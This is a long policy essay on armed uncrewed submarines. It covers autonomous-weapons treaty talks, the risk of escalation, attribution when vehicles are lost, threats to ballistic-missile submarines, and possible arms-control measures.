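Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and to report to a review conference in 2026. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, international forums had not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

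The consensus rule lets a single government block a text. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against, including Russia. Any treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, so one without the main naval powers would do little to restrict armed XLUUVs.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a similar position, and in 2021 it proposed that governments restrict the regulated weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their use. An XLUUV could meet those conditions through limits set before departure. But the Red Cross also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time, which is impossible while a vehicle is on silent patrol. A treaty that restricted only targets, duration,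 area and scale would therefore permit many uncrewed submarines that a supervision requirement would rule out.

### Whether the judgement expires

An article in War on the Rocks argues that people exercise their judgement when they authorise force, before the weapon leaves. On this view, a commander who studies an area, chooses a narrow list of targets and sets a time limit has made a human decision, which the machine carries out. The article adds that fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications would make such weapons increasingly important. A submarine crew that fires a homing torpedo also decides before the weapon finds its target, and few people say that such an attack lacks human control.

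The opposing answer, close to the concern that UNIDIR raised, is that a judgement is about particular circumstances and no longer holds when they change. Suppose that an event that would have changed the orders, such as a ceasefire or the rerouting of civilian ships, occurs on average once in 30 days. The chance that the commander's original judgement still holds is then about 97 per cent after one day, 77 per cent after eight days and 15 per cent after eight weeks. The real rate would vary widely between wars, and in a crisis such events could occur several times a day.

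Limits set before departure give people real control over an attack when the facts it depends on change more slowly than the vehicle makes contact. When those facts change faster, the attack depends on what the vehicle itself can detect. A submarine's class stays the same for years, the list of countries at war usually changes over weeks, shipping routes may shift within days, and a crew can surrender in minutes.

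The case for pre-set limits is fairly strong for a vehicle that hunts submarines in a small area of deep water, during open war, with permission to attack that expires after a day or two. It is weak for one that hunts surface ships for several weeks, because too much of what would make an attack lawful could change after departure. A navy could strengthen the second case by communicating with the vehicle more often. If it decided that the need for stealth ruled this out, it would be accepting attacks based on a judgement that nobody had recently checked.

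## Whether slow undersea warfare prevents rapid escalation

Long patrols let a commander's judgement go out of date, but they may also carry less risk of rapid escalation. Many people fear that autonomous weapons will widen a war before anyone can step in, and a vehicle that moves at jogging pace seems unlikely to do that.

Flash escalation happens when automated systems react to one another so quickly that a conflict grows before people can intervene. It is usually compared to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes as trading algorithms passed falling securities back and forth. Nobody has settled what caused the crash, but the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in Pennsylvania concludes that responses which each seem rational can combine into a disaster. Foreign Policy (2018) adds that battlefields have no equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers,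 which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said armed forces may not want to remove people from these decisions, but competition with faster rivals could push them to do it.

### The steps of a chain reaction

One side's weapon system detects the other's, classifies it as a threat and responds. The response triggers more systems, and the cycle repeats before people understand how it began. Let *R* be the average number of new incidents that each incident triggers, and *τ* the time that one round takes. The *n*th round then produces an average of *Rⁿ* new incidents, after a time *nτ*.

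If *R*, the average number of further incidents each incident causes, is below 1, the chain dies out. If *R* is 2 and each round takes ten seconds, the tenth round is complete in under two minutes and brings about 1,000 incidents. If each round takes 12 hours, the same growth takes five days, and a government that noticed the second round could prevent most of it. Real crises don't follow a formula, but this formula separates how fast incidents multiply from whether they multiply at all.

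Opposing vehicles can take days just to find each other under water. Suppose a vehicle can detect another quiet vehicle up to 2 nautical miles away on either side. At 6 knots, it covers 144 nautical miles and searches 576 square nautical miles a day. It would need about 17 days to search a patrol area 100 nautical miles on a side. If ten opposing vehicles were scattered through the area, the first meeting would come after a day or two on average. In a narrow strait, it might come within hours.

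Classifying the contact and responding to it are also slow. A vehicle that only listens may need tens of minutes to estimate the distance, and may still not be able to identify the contact. If the contact is 10 nautical miles away and moving off at 5 knots, a vehicle travelling at 6 knots needs ten hours to catch it.

One vehicle's reaction also does not spread easily to others. Trading algorithms all receive the same prices almost at once, whereas a submerged vehicle has little information beyond what its own sensors detect. It can warn others by sound, but only within range and at the risk of revealing itself. Explosions are a partial exception because distant vehicles may detect them within a minute or two. A vehicle instructed to treat a nearby explosion as an attack could react without receiving any message. Designers can avoid this by never allowing a sound to expand the range of targets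 a vehicle may attack.

Better communications would remove some of this protection. The undersea network the US Navy is seeking would help people recall a vehicle, but it could also carry one vehicle's false alarm to all the others.

High autonomy and low escalation speed can coexist. Flash escalation happens only when decisions are the slowest part of the cycle, as in cyber operations or missile defence, where removing a person saves most of the time. Between two submarines, movement takes most of the time, so a machine that decides in a millisecond instead of a minute saves very little. Crewed submarines have long combined delegation with a slow tempo. Borchert, Kraemer and Mahon (2017), in *Waiting for Disruption?!*, observe that submarine commands are at ease delegating tasks without constant monitoring, and that such monitoring could harm the mission.

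### A fast attack and a fast reply

The search may take weeks, but the attack takes minutes. A 45-knot torpedo covers 10 nautical miles in about 13 minutes, and 2 nautical miles in under three. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) explains that if, during that time, an Mk 48 torpedo detects another target within its search parameters, it will home on it without further human approval.

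Undersea warfare keeps its slow tempo only while both the incident and the response stay under water. If the target is an uncrewed vehicle, its owners may not learn of the attack for days. But if the target is a crewed surface ship, that ship or another nearby can usually send a distress call. The target's government may know within minutes, and can reply with aircraft and missiles.

Price and colleagues, all serving American officers, describe a fictional war that begins with an ordinary accident at sea. At 04:35 a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with a secret weapons package aboard. AI systems advising the American and Chinese leaders each interpret the other side's preparations as the start of an attack. American leaders order a show of force at 05:15, and Chinese leaders authorise a strike at 05:20. By 06:24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

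Neither side in the story lets a machine authorise lethal action. The scenario is an argument, not evidence of how leaders would behave, and it depends on them accepting an AI system's advice within minutes. But it does expose a gap in the argument that slowness prevents rapid escalation. The collision involved slow ships, and the fast systems that reacted to it were ashore. If an XLUUV sank the ship instead, the rest of the story could happen the same way.

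### Time without information

A slow crisis gives leaders time to think, but they may have little information to go on. In the earlier examples, a vehicle reports every 72 hours, one check-in in five fails for harmless reasons, and a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 hours on average. If such a fault silences the vehicle for good, there is a 27 per cent chance that it is lost after one missed check-in. After a second miss in a row, six days since the last contact, the chance is about 70 per cent.

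Even when the owners are sure that the vehicle is gone, they may not know why. If attacks destroyed vehicles a tenth as often as faults did, 1 loss in 11 would be due to an attack. Officials who expected war, and so thought attacks as common as faults, would put the chance of an attack at 1 in 2 on the same evidence, which is that the vehicle has stopped reporting.

In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter reasons from research on other kinds of escalation because uncrewed vessels have almost no operational record. Within hours of an attempted hack, an aerial drone returns to base, where technicians can examine it. Uncrewed ships and submarines stay out much longer, so it is harder to tell a fault from sabotage. Panter thinks officials may then have to ask whether the failure was the first attack of a war.

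Delayed reporting can make the loss of a vehicle more dangerous. A vehicle that sinks on Monday may not miss its second check-in until the following weekend, after a crisis has begun, and officials may connect the two. If ten vehicles all report at noon every third day, losses spread over three days are discovered in the same hour and look like a coordinated attack. Staggered check-ins would avoid this, though a fault in the vehicles' shared software could still silence several at once.

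Meanwhile, a state that did destroy the vehicle knows immediately. If several days pass without a protest, it may take the silence as acceptance and attack another vehicle.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how people react when it is unclear who carried out an attack. Hedgecock and Sukin (*Responding to Uncertainty*, 2023) surveyed members of the public about hypothetical attacks that varied in method, damage, time before discovery and certainty about who was responsible. Late discovery and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation after both physical attacks and cyberattacks. This suggests that the unexplained disappearance of an uncrewed submarine would produce less public pressure to retaliate than an open attack.

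Three years later, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested how cadets at the US Military Academy would respond to attacks that a government could deny because they were cyber operations or were carried out by a proxy group. The cadets were more inclined to escalate after these attacks than after undeniable ones, but they preferred milder forms of retaliation. The two results are compatible, since a victim can be certain who attacked and still face a denial. Neither experiment tested an undersea loss, but the earlier one is closer to a case in which a vehicle vanishes, and the later one to a case in which a government admits that its vehicle fired but blames the software.

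A government may also blame the wrong state. In the South China Sea, several countries with submarines have competing claims, so a victim would have more than one plausible suspect. *Can you have it both ways?* argues that anger makes the targets of an unclaimed attack confident about who did it, even on limited evidence, and reports an experiment with a fictional terrorist attack that partly supports this. A missing uncrewed submarine probably causes less anger than a bombing, so the effect should be weaker, but it could be strong if an unidentified vehicle sank a ship with people aboard.

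### The glider that China took

The main real case of one navy taking another's underwater vehicle occurred in the South China Sea on 15 December 2016. The American survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was about to recover two underwater gliders some 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one. The whole incident took place within 500 yards, according to *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016). The Americans radioed to demand the glider's return, but the Chinese crew said they were "returning to normal operations" and left.

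China gave a different account. Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016) quotes the defence ministry as saying that a naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device" and dealt with it to protect passing ships. That is hard to believe if the device's owners were radioing from a few hundred yards away.

The United States protested publicly and negotiated through diplomatic and military channels. By 17 December it had an understanding that China would return the glider. Donald Trump, then president-elect, accused China of stealing it and hours later tweeted that China should keep it. On 19 December a Chinese warship handed it to the destroyer USS *Mustin* near where the other ship had taken it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016). The United States did not retaliate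 militarily. Lawfare's *Water Wars* cites reports that an American official was glad the matter was over, while diplomats across Asia were puzzled that the response was so weak.

The case shows that governments can settle the loss of an uncrewed vehicle within days, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The glider was unarmed and one of about 130 that gathered unclassified data. Nobody was hurt, the Americans watched it happen, and China could give the glider back. If an XLUUV were destroyed while out of contact, there would again be no casualties, but none of the other conditions would apply.

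Knowing which navy did something does not show whether its government intended it. Although witnesses saw the glider being taken, the Pentagon was still trying a week later to establish whether the ship's crew or senior officials in Beijing had made the decision. A Chinese spokeswoman criticised people for asking.

Aerial drones provide more cases. Lin-Greenberg and Panter describe three, shown here with the glider.

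| Loss | Responsible | Owner's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Russian drone over Turkey, October 2015 | Turkey | Publicly ignored it |
| US Navy glider, December 2016 | China | Protested and got it back after four days |
| US Navy Global Hawk, 2019 | Iran | Cyberattack, no air strike |
| US Air Force MQ-9 over the Black Sea, March 2023 | Russia | No military retaliation |

A month after shooting down the Russian drone, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and this time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Price does not seem to explain the restraint over drones, since the Global Hawk cost $130 million, more than the US Navy's 2023 estimate for its next Orca. But the owner knew who was responsible in all four cases, so they provide little evidence about unexplained losses.

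### Experiments on lost drones

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the lack of a crew affects escalation. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died.

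None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of the aircraft, chance would have put all three in the crewed group 1 time in 35. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

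The experiment is good evidence that people distinguish between machines and crews, but its participants faced no live opponent and knew who had fired. The teams that lost drones also wanted to prevent another loss. One planned to send fighter escorts with later drones and threatened force if there was another attack. Lin-Greenberg expects countries to become less restrained after repeated losses, and sooner if they have few drones. A navy with six XLUUVs might become less restrained after losing two.

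Restraint after a loss may also encourage attacks. In a survey of the American public for *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Washington think tank CNAS, 72 per cent would support shooting down a rival's drone in disputed territory, against 45 per cent for a crewed aircraft. After losing a drone, 23 per cent would shoot down a rival aircraft in return, compared with 64 per cent after losing a crewed aircraft. These shares are not probabilities, but if they were, an encounter would lead to an attack and a reprisal 17 per cent of the time with drones and 29 per cent with crewed aircraft. Using drones would then lead to fewer such exchanges unless it caused at least 1.7 times as many encounters.

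Panter warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the possible losses seem small. A government that expects little reaction may send uncrewed vessels closer to a rival's coast, and the rival may conclude that an attack is coming. He also doubts that lessons from aircraft apply at sea.

All this research concerns the loss of machines. An armed XLUUV could also sink a crewed ship, the kind of loss after which all three of Lin-Greenberg's teams chose strikes.

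### Using the slow tempo

The slowness of uncrewed submarines limits escalation between them as long as both sides respond only under water and the owners use the extra days to intervene. Even then, the protection is incomplete because a recall order may take days to arrive. A government can still misjudge why a vehicle disappeared, or respond within an hour when a crewed ship sinks. Slowness also helps little if the first mistake is itself grave, as an attack on a missile submarine might be.

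Governments could prepare for the slower kind of crisis by deciding in advance how to treat a silent vehicle. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023), a mathematical model of attacks that are hard to attribute, finds that a defender deters better if it can commit beforehand to a plan for retaliation, though the plan should not always promise more retaliation after every warning sign. In the model, detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the defender cannot easily tell who made them. Seabed sensors that recorded an explosion but did not identify the attacker could have this effect.

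In peacetime, a navy could set a rule for how many check-ins a vehicle must miss, and what physical evidence investigators must find, before officials call the loss an attack. Publishing the rule might reassure rivals that a broken antenna won't start a war. But it would also show them how much they could destroy without provoking a response, as long as they left no wreckage that could identify them.

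## Armed uncrewed vehicles near ballistic-missile submarines

Losing a ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) could endanger a country's survival, while losing an uncrewed submarine would not. All of Britain's own nuclear weapons are on four SSBNs, and usually only one of them is on patrol. A machine that could follow that submarine and sink it on command would threaten Britain's entire ability to retaliate. The danger depends on whether such a machine could find and follow an SSBN, and on what the government that owns the SSBN would do if it thought one had.

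### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Some scientists expect submarines to lose their ability to hide. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked whether future technology would make the oceans transparent. Bradbury later wrote that they had found this at least likely by the 2050s, and that he could not see how methods of avoiding detection would keep up.

The argument depends more on the number of sensors than on any single one. An article from City St George's, a London university, describes how the optical fibres in an ordinary internet cable could register the pressure waves of a passing submarine, so a single transoceanic cable would work as an enormous underwater microphone. Cheap uncrewed boats carrying sonar and magnetometers would patrol for weeks at a time. Mishra, in *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?*, expects swarms of underwater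 drones to make submarines even harder to hide, though she concedes the technology needs time to mature.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. An abstract of his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, gives the reasons. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection now, while lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances. Only AI that processes passive sonar looks promising, but published results suggest gradual gains.

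Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects SSBNs to remain survivable for at least 20 years. One reason is background noise. Searching a large area requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still produce 24 false alarms a day. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as the British and French SSBNs HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009.

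Sanchez and Stefanick have the better evidence for the next two decades, because they argue from the physics of particular sensors. Bradbury recommends his own method for data that are "poor, uncertain and perhaps even speculative". The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* notes that Western experts were already worried about transparent oceans in the 1970s. But past false alarms don't rule out a real breakthrough in detection, and showing that each sensor is weak doesn't settle what many could detect together.

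Communication may be the main obstacle to combining sensors. According to Stefanick, sensors that pool their raw data can detect fainter submarines than sensors that share only their conclusions, but pooling raw data requires a fast link. Cables are fast enough, but acoustic modems are not. Dense sensor networks should therefore work best where a navy can lay and protect cables, mostly near its own coast, and SSBNs in the open ocean would be the last to lose their concealment.

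The United States is spending heavily on submarines on the assumption that they can stay hidden. Its next ballistic-missile submarines, the Columbia class, should cost about $128 billion, according to Cote's *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (2019).

### Three sensor networks

DARPA's Distributed Agile Submarine Hunting (DASH) concept combines fixed sensors with uncrewed hunters. In January 2026, Furgolle described its two parts, TRAPS and SHARK, as prototypes. TRAPS is a passive sonar that a ship leaves on the seabed. It reports contacts by sound to a relay at the surface. SHARK, which CSIS spells out as "Submarine Hold at RisK", is the vehicle with active sonar mentioned earlier.

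Furgolle says the US Navy plans to buy around 50 TRAPS modules. He calculates that about 25 would cover a square 200 nautical miles on a side, assuming each has a range of 20 nautical miles. But 25 circles of that radius have a combined area of about 31,400 square nautical miles, and the square has an area of 40,000, so the network would have gaps.

The range also assumes a submarine travelling at 15 knots. An SSBN on patrol can move at a few knots and make much less noise. If slowing down made it 20 decibels quieter, and sound spread equally in all directions, the range would fall to 2 nautical miles. The same square would then need about 2,500 modules. DASH may still work well against a fast-moving submarine, such as one trying to catch an aircraft carrier, but we can infer little from Furgolle's figure about how well it would work against an SSBN.

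China's Underwater Great Wall, announced in 2015, is meant to monitor the South China Sea permanently with fixed seabed equipment and mobile drones. Fibre-optic cables appear to link some of its hydrophones to the coast, which would give China the fast connection that sensors dropped in the open ocean lack. China's ballistic-missile submarines probably patrol in the South China Sea, so the network could protect them from American attack submarines as well as detect other countries' submarines.

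Project Cabot is part of Atlantic Bastion, a wider plan that Britain unveiled in February 2025. Its aerial, surface and underwater drones are meant to watch the North Atlantic permanently for Russian submarines. Stefanick thinks Russia's SSBNs probably stay in the Barents Sea, the Kara Sea and the waters around Kamchatka, so Atlantic Bastion should mostly encounter attack submarines. It would threaten Russian SSBNs only if they left those waters or if Britain and its allies moved the drones north.

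Both networks are therefore partly defensive, but some of their drones could move. A rival who sees a submarine-hunting vehicle leave port cannot tell whether it will guard a home strait or wait outside the rival's own base.

### Searching a million square nautical miles

A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and detects a submarine up to a distance *r* on either side sweeps an area of 2*rv* per hour. At 6 knots, with a detection range of 5 nautical miles, it sweeps 1,440 square nautical miles a day. A hundred such vehicles would sweep one million square nautical miles, about the size of the South China Sea, in about seven days.

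If the SSBN stayed still, one perfect sweep would find it. A moving SSBN may enter water that the vehicles have already searched. If *T* is the time for one sweep, the simplest model of a random search gives the chance of detecting the submarine by time *t* as

1 − exp(−*t*/*T*).

After one sweep the chance is 63 per cent. Stefanick notes that reaching 95 per cent takes about three times as long as one sweep, and reaching 99 per cent more than four times as long.

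| For one million square nautical miles | Detection range of 5 nautical miles | Detection range of half a nautical mile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicles sweep the area once | 7 days | 70 days |
| 100 vehicles have a 95% chance of detecting one SSBN | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 100 vehicles have a 99% chance | 1 month | 10½ months |
| Vehicles needed to watch the whole area at once | about 13,000 | about 1.3 million |

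The model leaves out several complications. An SSBN's movement would take it past a few more searchers, but false alarms, breakdowns and evasion would lengthen the search. Stefanick also estimates that American SSBNs can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, far more than the model's one million square nautical miles (3.4 million square kilometres).

Detecting a submarine once is also much easier than tracking it. A week after a sighting, an SSBN moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of more than two million square nautical miles, twice the size of the original search area. A navy that found one SSBN on Monday and another on Friday would not know where both were on Saturday unless something had followed the first.

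A government planning to destroy all of a rival's SSBNs at once would need to track them all simultaneously. If it had an 80 per cent chance of tracking each SSBN, and the chances were independent, it would have a 59 per cent chance of missing at least one of four boats. To be 90 per cent sure of tracking all four, it would need a chance of more than 97 per cent for each. A country with only one SSBN at sea lacks the protection that several boats provide.

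### Following a faster submarine

An uncrewed vehicle that found an SSBN would have trouble keeping up with it. If the SSBN speeds up from 5 knots to 15, a vehicle moving at 6 knots falls behind by 9 nautical miles every hour. It loses contact after about 33 minutes if its detection range is 5 nautical miles, and after about three minutes if the range is half a mile. The SSBN makes more noise at the higher speed, so the vehicle may hear it for somewhat longer. But a nuclear reactor can sustain the higher speed for weeks, while a battery-powered vehicle that sped up to follow would soon run out of energy.

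The vehicle would also have to keep manoeuvring to estimate its distance from the submarine if it used passive sonar. According to Stefanick, a single vehicle would need to be much more agile than its target to do this, and would also need more speed and endurance for a long trail. Several vehicles could instead compare bearings, but they would have to communicate, and the SSBN or its escorts might hear them. He concludes that uncrewed vehicles are unlikely to provide reliable covert trailing of SSBNs for a decade or two.

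Active sonar would give SHARK the distance directly, but it would also warn the SSBN's crew, who could change course or lead the vehicle towards friendly forces.

Waiting for an SSBN near its port or at a strait is more promising than searching the open ocean. The Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. A line of 14 vehicles could watch it if each had a detection range of 5 nautical miles. If the range were half a nautical mile, it would take 135. During the Cold War, American attack submarines often picked up Soviet SSBNs near port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that his staff "could do a body count" of them and knew exactly where they were.

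A rival's home waters are also where it can most easily find anything hunting its SSBNs. If an uncrewed vehicle would take 20 days on average to find an SSBN, and the defender's sensors would take 5 days on average to find the vehicle, the defender succeeds first 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick uses this reasoning to argue that new sensors favour the SSBN. The argument applies best to crewed attack submarines, which a navy cannot risk losing. A navy might willingly lose four cheap vehicles if a fifth found the SSBN, though the fifth would still have to keep up with it.

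### From a conventional attack to a nuclear crisis

The political scientist Barry Posen studied how a conventional war might become nuclear without either side wanting it to. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that the pressures of such a war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he presents such escalation as something that naturally accompanies ordinary fighting, not as a freak accident or a deliberate choice.

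The US Navy's Maritime Strategy of 1986 called for attack submarines to threaten Soviet ballistic-missile submarines throughout a war, including while the fighting was still conventional. In Filipoff's interview *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen says that this would have turned conventional fighting into "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. He feared that Moscow might use nuclear weapons to warn the United States to back off. Advocates of the strategy thought the threat would deter the Soviet Union from starting a war. Posen knows of no thorough search of Soviet archives that settles who was right.

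An armed uncrewed vehicle could set off the same process by mistake. The essay *Time to worry* (Hot Air, 2013) suggests that US forces might mistake a Chinese SSBN for another kind of submarine. An uncrewed vehicle's classifier could make the same error while the vehicle was out of contact. Both governments might at first fail to understand what had happened. The attacker would receive a report, perhaps days later, that its vehicle had sunk a submarine. The victim might take even longer to notice the loss, because SSBNs on patrol normally keep silent. If the victim found out first, the attacker could not explain or apologise for an attack it did not know about.

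A conventional campaign could also wear down a nuclear force without anyone misidentifying a target. In *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, an essay in Al Majalla, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge imagines China using attack submarines to blockade Taiwan. The US Navy would almost certainly hunt them, and the hunt would probably endanger the four SSBNs China had at the time. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being sunk in the confusion, the chance of losing at least one would be 34 per cent. Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that Chinese leaders could then reasonably fear that Washington was going after their deterrent, and might see limited nuclear use as the least bad response.

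In a reply published as Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Admiral Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, objected that Talmadge had not discussed how high the nuclear threshold would be, and he thought the chance of nuclear use very small. The National Interest's *The Next Big U.S.-China Military Challenge* argues that Chinese leaders have historically tolerated more nuclear vulnerability than Soviet leaders did, which gives some reason to hope that they would not escalate. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, praises Talmadge's article but describes the wider debate as mostly US-centric. None of these sources can show how Chinese leaders would react to losing an SSBN, because it has never happened. Talmadge's argument, however, requires only that nuclear use be more likely than military planners assume.

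Europe has a similar problem. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) calls the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation between NATO and Russia serious and underrated. The causes it lists include the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems and the poor state of Russia's command and communications. If a Russian SSBN missed a message because of a faulty transmitter while NATO vehicles were hunting attack submarines nearby, officials in Moscow might blame the vehicles.

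Uncrewed vehicles could make a conventional campaign harder to restrain. If American leaders decided on the fifth day of a war to stay away from China's SSBNs, they could tell crewed submarines at the next scheduled broadcast, but vehicles on the 72-hour schedule discussed earlier might not receive the order for three days. If leaders want SSBNs off limits, they need to write that into the vehicles' orders before departure.

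### Collisions and trailing

An encounter could cause a crisis even if the vehicle carried no weapons. A tracker with a short detection range has to stay close to its target, where a sudden turn could cause a collision. After *Le Triomphant* collided with a British submarine in 2009, France first announced that it had probably hit a shipping container. Britain and France, as allies, could share information about what had happened. A Chinese or Russian SSBN captain who heard a bang near the stern during a crisis might suspect a mine or a torpedo, and would have to break radio silence to ask whether a war had begun.

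More vehicles would make collisions more frequent. If they move independently, encounters between two sides' craft increase with the product of their numbers, so doubling both fleets would quadruple the encounters. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Forget transparent seas. What's the plan to deal with crowded oceans?* argues that navies should worry more about crowded, hostile waters than transparent ones. That seems right for accidents, at least, because a sea full of machines could endanger SSBNs even if no navy could reliably track the submarines.

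An SSBN crew that discovered a vehicle following them would not know whether it was gathering intelligence or waiting for an order to attack, and its owners might not have decided how to use it. Removing the vehicle's weapons would help only somewhat, because it could still report the SSBN's position and let others attack. A patrol aircraft 200 nautical miles away, flying at 400 knots, could arrive in half an hour.

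Communication limits make an armed tracker more alarming than an unarmed one. To be useful in a first strike, an unarmed vehicle must transmit its position, which requires an outgoing link and may reveal the vehicle. An armed vehicle already beside the SSBN needs only to receive a short broadcast. A government that wanted to attack several SSBNs at once would therefore have a strong reason to arm the trackers and let them carry out the attack. Its rival could not tell whether the vehicles needed a final order or already had permission to fire.

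Timing would also affect how a rival interpreted the trackers. Posen feared that the US Navy would want to rush attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis, because trailing SSBNs as they left port was much easier than finding them later. He thought this could speed up the crisis and produce an unnecessary war. Slow vehicles would strengthen the incentive to move early. At 6 knots, a vehicle takes about a week to travel 1,000 nautical miles, so a government would have to send it before knowing whether the crisis would pass. Keeping vehicles permanently outside the rival's base would avoid the rush, but the rival would then face a constant threat in peacetime.

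The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that better anti-submarine forces could pressure China to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China's adversaries might then hunt its SSBNs harder. If China doubted that its communications would survive, it might also let SSBN crews launch without a fresh order in some circumstances, which would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Giving uncrewed trackers more authority could therefore lead a rival to give its submarine crews more authority over nuclear weapons.

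All of these responses depend on what a government believes about the trackers. Even if Sanchez is right that SSBNs remain very hard to find, a navy could cause alarm by claiming it can find them. Furgolle notes that the sea is opaque enough that outsiders could not check such a claim. A country with a small SSBN force might have to plan for the claim being true even if its engineers doubted it.

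### Vehicles that guard an SSBN

The same machines could make SSBNs safer. An SSBN is most exposed near its base, where a hostile submarine can wait for it. Uncrewed vehicles could search the exit route before it sails, and underwater robots could inspect its hull for tracking devices.

Once at sea, an SSBN that might have a follower could pass through a line of friendly sensors. A hostile vehicle following it would come within their range, so the SSBN would not need to detect the vehicle on its own. CIA analysts in the Cold War called this "delousing".

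It would usually be safer for a vehicle to protect an SSBN by patrolling its exit route or keeping watch at the edge of a protected area than by travelling beside it. A slow, noisy escort could reveal the submarine, and an enemy could track the escort by any regular reports it sent.

Stefanick argues that protecting SSBNs with new technology is cheaper and easier than threatening them. Sensors near the defender's own coast are simpler to install and repair, and the defender can use aircraft and surface ships that an attacker cannot safely bring into the area. The argument is persuasive for Russia and China, which already keep their SSBNs in defended waters (bastions). It matters less to the United States, whose SSBNs patrol alone across much larger areas.

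Guard vehicles could still make a conventional war worse for the other side. Posen thought the United States could keep the best Soviet attack submarines at home defending the bastions without attacking SSBNs, because the existence of American attack submarines was enough. If cheap vehicles took over guard duty, those crewed Soviet submarines could hunt convoys instead. A rival that lost this advantage might attack the guard vehicles, and fighting near the SSBNs would begin anyway.

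Neighbouring countries may also doubt that a guard is defensive. The Carnegie Endowment warns that China's efforts to protect SSBNs in the South China Sea could look like an attempt to dominate the region. Armed guards with permission to attack any unidentified submerged contact would make that fear more justified and could endanger neighbours' submarines. Unarmed guards that reported contacts to people ashore would provide much of the protection with less risk.

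### Restraints and how to check them

Because navies keep submarine operations extremely secret, the Carnegie Endowment considers a formal, verifiable arms control agreement between the United States and China unlikely, and recommends unilateral steps and confidence-building measures. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* lists legal limits and agreed norms among the options but describes them as inadequate on their own, citing experience with aerial drones. Some restraints would still be easier to verify than others.

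Governments could agree not to arm vehicles that operate near ballistic-missile submarines. Inspectors could check that a vehicle is unarmed by opening its payload bay at a pier, but few navies would let a rival's inspectors that close, and crews could load weapons later at sea. A limit on vehicle length would be easier to check. A heavyweight torpedo is about 6 m long, so a shorter vehicle could not carry one inside. Satellites could measure vehicles in the open, although public estimates of the length of China's largest craft changed by several metres within a year. Vehicles under the limit could still carry lightweight torpedoes or explosive charges, and even unarmed vehicles could guide an attack by other forces.

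**Excluded areas.** A government could promise to keep its submarine-hunting vehicles out of waters where a rival's ballistic-missile submarines patrol. The rival could check compliance with its own sensors, so neither side would have to admit inspectors. China could use its Underwater Great Wall for this in the South China Sea. A captured vehicle would be good evidence of a violation. A sonar recording would be less convincing to outsiders, and publishing it might reveal how well the sensors worked.

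Such an area has to be large. If it were a square 200 nautical miles on a side, the hundred vehicles in the earlier example could sweep it in under seven hours at a detection range of 5 nautical miles. An agreement that confined SSBNs to an area that small would protect them only as long as everybody obeyed it. Large areas cause political problems, because several countries claim parts of the South China Sea and would not want to give China a private zone there. The United States would also object if Chinese attack submarines could shelter in the same waters.

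The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for signalling and manoeuvring, and naval officers met regularly to discuss violations. A similar agreement for uncrewed submarines could set minimum distances, ban mock attacks and provide a quick channel for reporting collisions. Each side could check incidents against its own sonar and navigation records.

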